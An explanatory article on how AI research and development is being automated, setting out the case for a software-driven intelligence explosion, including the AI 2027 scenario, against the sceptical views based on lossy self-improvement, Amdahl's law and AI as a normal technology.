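# Scenarios for the Automation of AI Research and Development

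## What it means to automate AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes gathering data, inventing training methods, writing and testing code and, on a broad definition, designing better chips. People did all of this work for most of the field's history, but the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day) now give a growing part of it to the models themselves. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do any part of this work, from writing a few lines of code to choosing research directions.

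Automating AI research attracts attention because it creates a feedback loop in which each better AI system can help more with building the next. Some researchers expect this loop to speed up AI progress enormously. Others expect it to fade, or to run into tasks that only people can do. Much of this disagreement is about what AI research consists of.

### The work of building a frontier model

Most of the work happens before the model exists. A researcher proposes an idea, such as a change to the model's internal architecture or a new way of filtering its training text, and designs an experiment to test it. The experiment normally uses a much smaller model than the one the company intends to release, because testing every idea at full size would cost far too much. Someone then writes the code, starts the job on a cluster of specialised chips and watches for problems. If the job crashes, someone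 has to reproduce the error, trace its cause and change the code. When the experiment finishes, researchers judge whether the change helped, whether the gain came from the idea or from an accident of the set-up, and whether it would hold in a far larger model, and they use the answers to come up with new ideas.

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of the research organisation Epoch AI and sorted their accounts into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. In these accounts, high-level planning took relatively little time, but a project's productivity depended on it, while coding and monitoring training runs took up much of the day. An AI system that automates half of a team's working hours therefore does not necessarily automate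 half of what determines the team's results.

Experiments also have to share a limited supply of chips. Research compute is the computing power a company spends on experiments, as distinct from final training runs or running AI systems as researchers. Somebody has to decide which ideas deserve a large share of it, and when there isn't enough to test every idea, that decision affects the direction of the research.

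Eventually the company combines the changes that worked in small tests and commits to the final training run. In this stage, called pre-training, the model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection. Training runs can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), and engineers watch the logs throughout for failing hardware and other faults. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant or agent. Developers show it examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Evaluation is formally the last stage, but in practice it runs alongside all the others. Teams test what the model can do, how reliably it follows instructions and whether it could cause harm, and managers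 use the results to decide whether to release it.

### Engineering tasks and scientific tasks

Research engineers and research scientists do most of this work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) assigns engineers the tasks that consist mainly of coding, such as implementing an experiment, keeping it from crashing, fixing bugs, finding efficiency gains and collecting datasets. Scientists' tasks concern discovery and include forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting unexpected results, choosing between ideas and allocating compute. In practice the roles overlap, and many scientists also debug code.

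The same paper also ranks the tasks by how hard they look to automate. Software and hardware engineering comes first, as the easiest, followed by conducting experiments, then ideation (proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them), and finally strategy and leadership, which means setting a direction and deciding priorities. The order is approximate, since planning a large new software system can take more sophistication than running a simple experiment. The harder tasks require, above all, research taste, the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

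An ordinary career follows the same progression. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a new employee who repairs a broken export button, a more experienced one who investigates why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people, who decide what the team should build next quarter. AI systems took up the engineering tasks first. How far they will progress, and how soon, is one of the main points in dispute.

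### From assistance to full automation

Assistance means that a person does the task with help from an AI system. In 2023 this mostly meant asking a chatbot for a snippet of code and pasting it into a text editor. Researchers express the benefit as uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a worker's or a company's research output; an uplift of 2 means twice the output.

Delegation begins when a person hands over a whole task and checks the result. In an example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster. In about two hours, Claude isolated the obscure debugging setting at fault and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two to three days. How much people can delegate depends partly on a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete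 with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take, so a system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

Finer gradations exist. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, use a scale that runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, full autonomy. At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of a task under close direction while people make the calls and stitch the pieces together. At level 4, "AI leads", agents carry out most of a task from a high-level request, and people supervise, correct the course and approve the output. (An agent here is an AI system that acts on its own over many steps, running code and using other software as it goes.)

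AI R&D is fully automated when AI systems do all the work without needing people. This takes more than good coding, because research also involves reviewing work and making decisions. Pistillo and colleagues divide the decisions into direction-setting, which covers the choice of questions and experiments, and authorisation, which covers steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as approving a large training run or releasing a model. A company can automate nearly all of the execution and still have people review work and make these decisions. In one Anthropic safety project from April 2026, agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. A company might also require human approval for decisions its systems could make well on their own, so people may remain in a process that no longer needs them.

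According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, AI agents write most of the code at leading AI companies by late 2026, and Anthropic rates Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI R&D work. People still set the higher-level research directions and make the major go/no-go decisions. Anthropic does not report that Claude operates fully autonomously in any part of the work it measured.

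### The feedback loop

The idea that machines might surpass their makers is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, suggested that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good's more famous paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Writers often quote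 Good's conclusion that this machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" but, as Gizmodo does, leave out the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's argument starts from a machine that beats people at everything. The present-day version needs only systems that are good at AI research, and it can begin while they are still bad at parts of it. In plain steps, following Chan and colleagues, it goes like this:

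1. A developer trains a model that can do some research tasks.
2. The developer runs many copies of the model alongside its human staff. Its effective research labour grows, meaning human and AI research work together, counted in human-researcher equivalents.
3. This larger workforce finds better algorithms, data and training methods.
4. The next model, which builds on those finds, does more of the research, does it better or costs less to run, and so the same chips support a larger workforce. The process returns to step 2.

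Such loops are not new. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips, yet people remained in charge of that process for decades. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may differ in how much it contributes to its own successor. As AI systems replace people in a growing share of research tasks, each software advance speeds up more of the work.

In current usage, an intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next. Some writers reserve the term for a system that designs and builds its successor entirely on its own.

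The loop can pass through hardware or software, and the software route is much faster. A better chip has to be designed, manufactured and installed in a data centre, which needs a building and a power supply, and this typically takes years. A better training method is a change to code and data, and once it has produced a better model, the developer can put that model to work on research almost immediately. Software progress can also help a company get more out of the chips it already owns, because much of it consists of gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance. For this reason, much of the debate concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code alone while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. The software route still has delays, since a new generation of models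 may have to wait for a training run of several months, but developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training.

The four steps do not guarantee that each turn of the loop will be quicker than the last, because easy discoveries tend to come first and later ones take more work. Economists use r, the returns to research effort, for the number of times AI software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress under full automation accelerates, because the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant pace, and if r is below 1, it slows.

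That reasoning assumes that extra researchers can keep contributing, but they may not be able to without chips to test their ideas on. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as research compute. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, so adding researchers without adding compute eventually makes little difference.

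### Five trajectories

*When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026, is the report of a closed-door workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. Over a day and a half, AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society discussed how AI contributes to AI research, where that could lead, which indicators would distinguish the possible paths and what policymakers might do. The report's contributors ranged from Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, to Sayash Kapoor, who with Arvind Narayanan has argued for treating AI as a "normal technology".

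Participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues report that the camps kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. The report describes four such pictures. In an explosion, AI systems do a growing share of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and human involvement drops toward zero as AI becomes far more capable than people. A fizzle begins the same way, but the research yields too little to keep the improvements compounding, and capabilities level off relatively early. The third picture is named after Amdahl's law, a computer science principle that the parts of a system that have not been sped up limit the speed of the whole. In this picture, AI accelerates some research activities, but the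 ones it cannot do limit overall progress, and people stay closely involved. In the expanding pie, progress may be very fast, but researchers keep finding that the next advance requires a new kind of contribution that AI systems cannot make, so people remain central.

These dynamics are simplified, and more than one could apply. For instance, research might follow Amdahl's law for some years and then accelerate sharply once AI can do the last difficult task.

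The workshop's list omits a fifth possibility, which is that companies or governments could choose to hold AI research below the speed that the technology allows. Anthropic has said, as Scientific American reported in June 2026, that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider tying continued development to adequate safety measures, or capping how far capabilities may rise within a given period. But Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing its lead to a rival, so proposals for pacing AI research tend to include ways to check that everyone else has slowed down too.

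## The case for a software-driven intelligence explosion

Researchers who take a software-driven intelligence explosion seriously make different claims about it. Eth and Davidson (2025) give the most detailed argument in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research non-profit Forethought. They consider what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed, and put the probability of an explosion at between 30% and 60%. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published a month later, narrates one such explosion month by month. Chan and colleagues give no probability, but conclude that an explosion is consistent with the existing evidence, much of which is preliminary or indirect, and that governments should prepare for one.

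Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, co-wrote this last paper with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and others. At least three of them, including Pachocki and Clark, hold positions at companies that are trying to automate AI research. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on their argument.

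### Five premises

Stripped down, the argument has five premises:

1. AI systems reach expert level at AI research, including the parts that need judgement.
2. A developer can copy such a system at once and run it in very large numbers.
3. The copies improve AI software much faster than today's human staff.
4. Better software enlarges the workforce in turn.
5. No friction stops this loop before it has squeezed years of progress into months.

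The argument depends most on the claim about friction. Someone can accept every earlier claim and still expect only a burst of fast progress that fades as good ideas run out or experiments wait for chips. Eth and Davidson's estimate of 30–60% assumes that AI systems can do all the research and that nobody deliberately slows them down, so it mostly reflects doubt about whether the loop would keep accelerating. Anyone who also doubts that AI will reach expert level soon would have to lower the estimate further.

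### Why AI research might come before other work

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why AI systems might master AI research before, say, accountancy. The work is mostly digital, so an agent needs neither a robot body nor a wet laboratory. Much of it has a clear measure of success, such as whether a new training method reaches a given score with less computing power, so an agent can make a change, read the result and try again. AI companies also know their own workflows better than those of any other business, and they have a strong commercial motive, since automated research would give them an edge over their rivals. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson adds that the companies that build the models also produce the most relevant training material, which is examples of people doing AI research.

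These reasons apply more to engineering than to choosing what to study. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expect AI systems to take over implementing experiments before selecting them, because examples of code are plentiful and code is easier to evaluate. Running a program's tests takes minutes, but finding out whether a research direction is worthwhile may take months. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires AI systems to be good at both engineering and choosing what to study.

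Proponents respond mainly by citing the trend. Time horizons doubled about every seven months at first, and have doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from this trend to project that by mid-2028, AI systems will complete AI research projects that take people several months, though they call the extrapolation tentative. At Anthropic, the share of AI R&D work that Claude leads rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

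### How large the workforce could be

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce with a single division. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI alone has enough computing power for running models to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, models produced an average of about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which serves as the estimate for one researcher's working day. So:

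10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is 20 million researcher-equivalents. The number of tokens needed for a day's work could be ten times higher or lower, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers. Davidson told Transformer that the top people behind the biggest innovations might number only in the "double digits".

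The calculation uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, though a company with customers could not spare most of it. A tenth of that capacity would still support 2 million researcher-equivalents. The more fragile assumption is that an expert-level system will need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do. The RE-Bench figure is not enough to establish this, because it comes from systems that were not yet experts. As Transformer reported in 2025, models outperformed people on these tasks for the first two hours and then fell behind. Those models wrote half a million tokens while attempting a day's work, and matching a day of an expert's work could take far more.

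Eth and Davidson consider a pessimistic case in which the first systems to match human experts need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second of thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, roughly the size of the existing staff. Full automation would arrive without a sudden jump in research labour, so the premise about numbers would fail, at least initially.

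They expect this shortfall to be temporary because running costs keep falling. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. At those rates, a thousandfold cost disadvantage would disappear in one to three years. Expensive early systems would therefore be more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one, provided that costs fall at expert level as they have at lower levels.

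A head count also leaves out some advantages of software workers. They can work around the clock, and a developer can have one system work out a research plan and then copy it, so that every copy starts with the same understanding. The developer can also run some copies faster to work on the most urgent problem. But millions of researchers may duplicate one another's work, and some problems have to be solved in sequence however many workers are available.

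### From a larger workforce to an accelerating one

Chan and colleagues argue that more researchers would mean faster progress by asking readers to imagine the reverse. If AI companies had a tenth of their researchers, or if those researchers worked ten times more slowly, progress would probably slow dramatically. The comparison is suggestive but not symmetrical, because a company that lost most of its staff would keep its most valuable projects, while one that gained millions would have to find useful work for them. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and their rough guess is that full automation might shorten this to a month or two.

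That would be a large speed-up, but an explosion requires progress to keep getting faster. Eth and Davidson illustrate the difference with a toy model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two systems. Suppose each further doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before. Two systems need three months to write the next six papers, and four systems need four and a half months to write the next eighteen. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows even though the number of AI systems keeps growing.

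Suppose instead that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. Two systems finish the next three papers in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the previous one. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 only in the second.

Taken literally, the second version of the model reaches infinite progress after eight months, which is impossible. Fixed hardware must impose some limit, and the loop has to slow as it approaches it. Eth and Davidson doubt that the limit lies just above human level. By a rough estimate of the brain's processing power, a person's learning from birth to productive adulthood takes about 10²⁴ operations, while the largest AI training runs of early 2025 used close to 10²⁶. If that comparison is fair, AI training could become at least a hundred times more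 efficient before it matched human learning.

Other obstacles could stop the loop well before any such limit. Experiments need computing power, training runs take months, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Eth and Davidson propose a way around each. Researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Developers could rely more on post-training and use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If AI systems did 95% of the tasks, people could concentrate on the remaining 5%, which would get about twenty times as much human effort as before.

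Some of these workarounds already exist on a small scale, but others have yet to be invented, and the argument relies partly on automated researchers inventing them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, and no direct evidence on how much lengthy processes would slow progress.

AI software could improve a lot even if progress slows over time. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, progress slows from the first month onwards, but software improves about 30-fold in the first year. They consider that roughly comparable to the recent yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined, and it would come when AI systems could already do all AI research.

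### *AI 2027* as a worked example

*AI 2027* presents the argument as a dated scenario. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, founded the AI Futures Project after leaving the company in 2024. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through a series of models called Agent-1 to Agent-4, and gives a multiplier for algorithmic progress at each stage. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

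| Date in the scenario | What the AI systems can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 speeds up coding but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as top experts at research engineering, with the research taste of a below-average company scientist | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a "superhuman coder", better, faster and cheaper than the best engineers | 4 |
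| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies do most of the research, and people help with taste and planning | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI systems do the best researcher's whole job, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 25 |
| September 2027 | A single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person | 50 |

The scenario has two endings, one of which is a slowdown. In the faster one, an AI system vastly better than any human researcher arrives in November 2027, followed in December by one that beats people at every cognitive task.

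The scenario's speed-ups in algorithmic progress are small relative to the AI workforces that produce them. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but the pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples because coding is just one part of research. In September, it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at about fifty times human speed. This is equivalent to about 15 million researchers, close to Chan and colleagues' central estimate, but progress is only 50 times faster because a shortage of chips limits experiments. The scenario therefore allows for severe bottlenecks but still reaches an explosion, because a fiftyfold speed-up, if it lasts, produces about a year of algorithmic progress every week.

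To get the dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people working alone, with no increase in computing power for training, would take to get from one milestone to the next. They then applied the speed-up that AI would provide. Getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would most likely take people about four years. The next step would take 19 years, and the last, to a system far better than people at every cognitive task, would take 95 years. With AI speeding up the work by a factor that rises from 5 to 2,000, all three steps would take about one year.

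Both sets of numbers are largely judgement, as the forecasters say, and the ranges are very wide. For the 95-year step, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Their median date for the final milestone was April 2028, with an interval from June 2027 to some time after 2100, and even that range assumed a superhuman coder in March 2027. *AI 2027* is best read as one detailed scenario among the many that these forecasts allow.

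### How the forecast has fared

When *AI 2027* appeared, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for such systems to arrive, but their median estimates were later. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In July 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note that moved the forecast back by a year and a half. In December, the group replaced its method with the one in *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old method had, in significant part because it assumed smaller speed-ups from AI before that point. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Kokotajlo as writing that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

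In early 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. The group was now tracking an "automated coder", a slightly less demanding milestone than the superhuman coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update attributes the change partly to results from newer models and to a new estimate that time horizons were doubling faster. According to the *AI 2027 Update* from the forecasting company FutureSearch, the group drifted towards FutureSearch's more conservative dates during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" in early 2026.

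In its next update, in mid-2026, the AI Futures Project judged that the world was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group also projected the date from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up coding and from AI companies' revenue. The results were similar, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three projections and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

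The scenario got some of 2026 right. It titled its section on early 2026 "Coding Automation", which the group now considers very accurate, and its estimate that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to a later measurement of seven. But it also had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which has not happened. The speed-up of research also lags further behind the scenario than most quantities the group tracks. Kokotajlo's central estimate in the mid-2026 update was that AI had doubled the speed of coding, which implies a smaller gain for research as a whole. This matters more than the error about China, because the research speed-up drives everything the scenario describes for 2027.

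The group has also added to its model the time needed to train a new system before software improvements take effect, which makes very fast intelligence explosions less likely. Its projected dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

### OpenAI's two deadlines

In October 2025, Pachocki said OpenAI expected to have AI systems that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, The Information reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an "internal goal" and said the company might fail to reach it.

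In July 2026, senior OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that for most tasks he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest model, over a human research intern. On 6 September, OpenAI said it had reached its first goal, an automated research intern. The company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI also reported "strong progress" towards its March 2028 goal.

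Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI judged its success by its own metrics. The company reported that, as of mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still decide what needs doing, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work they hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

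The figure is also far smaller than the workforce that Chan and colleagues calculate. For every thousand researchers, it comes to about 3,100 agent-workdays a day, while the company's chips could in principle support 20 million. The units may not match exactly, but that would not explain such a large gap. A shortage of computing power for running agents is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on their use. A more likely limit is the amount of work that people can specify, trust an agent to do and check afterwards. GPT-6, released the same month as the announcement, still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The intern also works on problems that somebody else has defined, whereas the first premise of the explosion argument requires a system that can also find the problems.

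## The case that research speeds up without running away

Most skeptics of an intelligence explosion accept that systems like OpenAI's research intern speed up research, and some expect very fast progress. They doubt that the speed-up will keep reinforcing itself, and their reasons match three of the scenarios from the CSET workshop: the fizzle, the bottleneck described by Amdahl's law, and the expanding pie.

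Writers often mix these reasons, but each leads to a different conclusion. Suppose an AI system mastered the last research task that people do today. If that task was the bottleneck, research could then accelerate sharply. If improvements yield too little, not much would change. And if new research tasks keep appearing, researchers would already have moved on to them.

### Lossy self-improvement

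The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert described one version of the fizzle in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026). He breaks recursive self-improvement into three conditions: models can keep producing improved models, each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the process loses no efficiency as it goes. Lambert agrees that models are becoming central to building models, but he expects friction to undermine all three conditions. In hindsight, progress would look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve. This outcome is milder than the workshop report's fizzle, in which capabilities level off.

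One source of friction is that automated research works best when it has a single number to improve. Autoresearch, a tool by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, lets agents run experiments to lower a model's test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. But a model with a lower loss is not always more useful to people. Turning a raw model into a good assistant requires developers to track many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without weakening the model's other abilities. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and an agent that is good at improving one score may not be able to do that.

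Between 2017 and 2022, many researchers had similarly high hopes for AutoML, a set of methods that search automatically for better model designs and settings, but it never changed Lambert's job. AutoML is an imperfect precedent, because it mostly searched among options that people had laid out in advance, whereas today's agents can write new code and propose their own options. Lambert expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top AI researchers soon.

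Adding more agents also brings repetition, because copies of the same model tend to come up with similar solutions. People still have to supervise them, too. A researcher who goes from writing code alone to directing three or four agents gains a lot. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40 agents, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Lambert expects AI systems to run into the same problem if they manage the agents instead.

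Other observers put more weight on the number of agents. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball predicted that each frontier company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Lambert does not dispute that companies can run that many agents, but he disputes that they can direct them all at one problem. OpenAI's figure for August 2026, 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, is close to the three or four agents in Lambert's example. This could mean that researchers are already near the limit of what they can usefully delegate, or that the growth Ball predicted has only just begun.

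The remaining friction is that people decide who gets computing power. AI companies raise enormous sums and have to divide their chips between research and paying customers, so their leaders argue over which projects to back. Lambert expects this to continue however good the models become, but thinks it only slightly affects the pace of improvement. Early gains from AI assistance came from local optimisations that used less than $1 million of resources a day, and Lambert doubts that a company would let AI systems run experiments worth billions of dollars entirely on their own. Unlike the other frictions, this one is a company policy, which a company could change if it came to trust its systems.

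Much of the work could still be automated. Lambert says AI systems are taking over engineering now and will move on to basic model research, such as choosing architectures and settings. To go further, they would have to either coordinate thousands of agents or discover a new kind of method, comparable to models that reason at length before answering. Lambert sees no simple way to reach that stage by extending current methods.

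Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction author, estimates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the AI research feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple feedback model, this would mean that each gain produces only a tenth to a fifth as much further gain. A boost from outside the loop, such as a larger supply of chips, would grow by a total of 11–25% before the further gains died out. The estimate depends heavily on r, the returns to research effort, which is hard to measure. Naam also points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and says that "I could well be next".

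People who expect an explosion reply that these losses reflect the limits of current systems. A model with better judgement would waste fewer experiments and divide work among other agents more sensibly. Toner and colleagues show how the two camps can interpret the same weakness differently. At the time of their workshop, frontier models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer, and predict a quick improvement once developers fixed it.

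Lambert's point about narrow metrics may answer this. Better models may well waste less effort on problems with a clear score, but that doesn't show they will get better at choosing what to score. The argument would be weaker if models trained mainly on checkable tasks also turned out to have good research judgement. Lambert considers that a big leap but doesn't prove it cannot happen.

### A pace set by the slowest tasks

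The bottleneck view can be right even if improvements do not become weaker, as long as some part of the work stays slow. Amdahl's law gives a formula for how much that part limits the overall speedup.

If a research project lasts 100 days and AI systems make 80 days' worth of the work run 100 times faster, that work takes 0.8 days. The other 20 days' worth depends on people and takes as long as before. The project now lasts 20.8 days, so it is only about 4.8 times faster (100 ÷ 20.8), even though most of the work runs 100 times faster.

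In general, if a share p of the work runs s times faster and the rest is unchanged:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if the AI systems did their 80% instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never run more than five times faster. Making the systems faster soon stops helping, while giving them a larger share of the work helps enormously:

| Share of the work that runs 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole |
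|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 95% | 16.8 |
| 99% | 50.3 |
| 100% | 100 |

If one forecaster expects AI systems to take over 80% of research and another expects 99%, their forecasts for the speed of research differ by a factor of ten, though the two percentages may sound close. The fiftyfold speed-up that *AI 2027* reaches in September 2027 would require 99%.

Software engineering offers a rough test because coding agents spread there early. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, divides the job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody understands well enough to take responsibility for. In a 2026 conference keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging made up perhaps a third of the work. If AI systems cut the time for that third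 to zero and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.5 times. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan reports that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster. That is consistent with Amdahl's law, though the one-third estimate and "moderately" are too imprecise for a strict test.

The same reasoning leads to very different forecasts for AI research. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a 60% or higher chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor. In a direct response, *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, hashcollision puts that chance below 10% but considers such a system possible by 2036.

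Much of the disagreement is about whether AI that can automate many pieces of research can also run the whole process. hashcollision expects AI agents in 2028 to write much of the code at frontier companies, draft experiment plans, tune smaller models and run large batches of experiments. It is less clear that they will be able to choose research directions, divide scarce computing power, build trustworthy evaluations or interpret ambiguous results. If they can't, people would stay on as supervisors and decision-makers.

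The whole research process is harder to automate than its parts, because a small mistake in choosing data or reading a test result can spoil everything that follows. If a project has ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, and any failure ruins the result, the project succeeds only about 60% of the time. Companies catch many such mistakes through layers of human review, so an automated process would need equally good checks. hashcollision adds that chip supply and the length of training runs would slow even a fully automated loop.

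Proponents of an explosion accept the arithmetic but do not think the human share will stay fixed. Eth and Davidson expect human effort on the last 5% of tasks to increase twentyfold, which matches the limit that Amdahl's law sets at that point, but they treat this as a stage on the way to automating the remaining tasks. Faster research would also bring full automation sooner. If automating the last 20% of the work would take ten years at the old pace, it would take about two with research running 4.8 times faster, and possibly less as AI systems take over more tasks.

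This calculation assumes that progress on the automated tasks helps with the others. According to Toner and colleagues, people who expect slow progress may believe that the tasks AI systems take over first are unusually easy to define, describe and assess. In that case, two years of fast progress might make AI agents far better at coding but no better at choosing a research direction, and research would only reach the next obstacle sooner.

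Some early evidence suggests that AI could speed up research without setting off runaway progress. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested frontier agents on the central questions of two unpublished research papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the result is weak evidence of how long this gap between engineering and research ability will last. The absence of a visible obstacle is just as hard to interpret. Toner and colleagues note that it could mean either that no major bottleneck exists or that research has not yet reached it.

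### Research that keeps growing

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, whereas in the expanding-pie picture, new work for people keeps appearing as AI systems take over the old. The workshop report's diagram of this idea is adapted from one that Kapoor posted online in September 2025.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change society through the same slow process as earlier inventions, and that people can and should stay in control of it. "Normal" does not mean minor here, since the essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. New methods have to become products, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work, with limits on speed at every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades and reject a "fast takeoff".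 They describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than today and controlling it is a growing part of people's jobs.

Electricity is one of their main examples. In the keynote, Narayanan describes factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The benefits came about 40 years later, after factories had rearranged their floors around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers.

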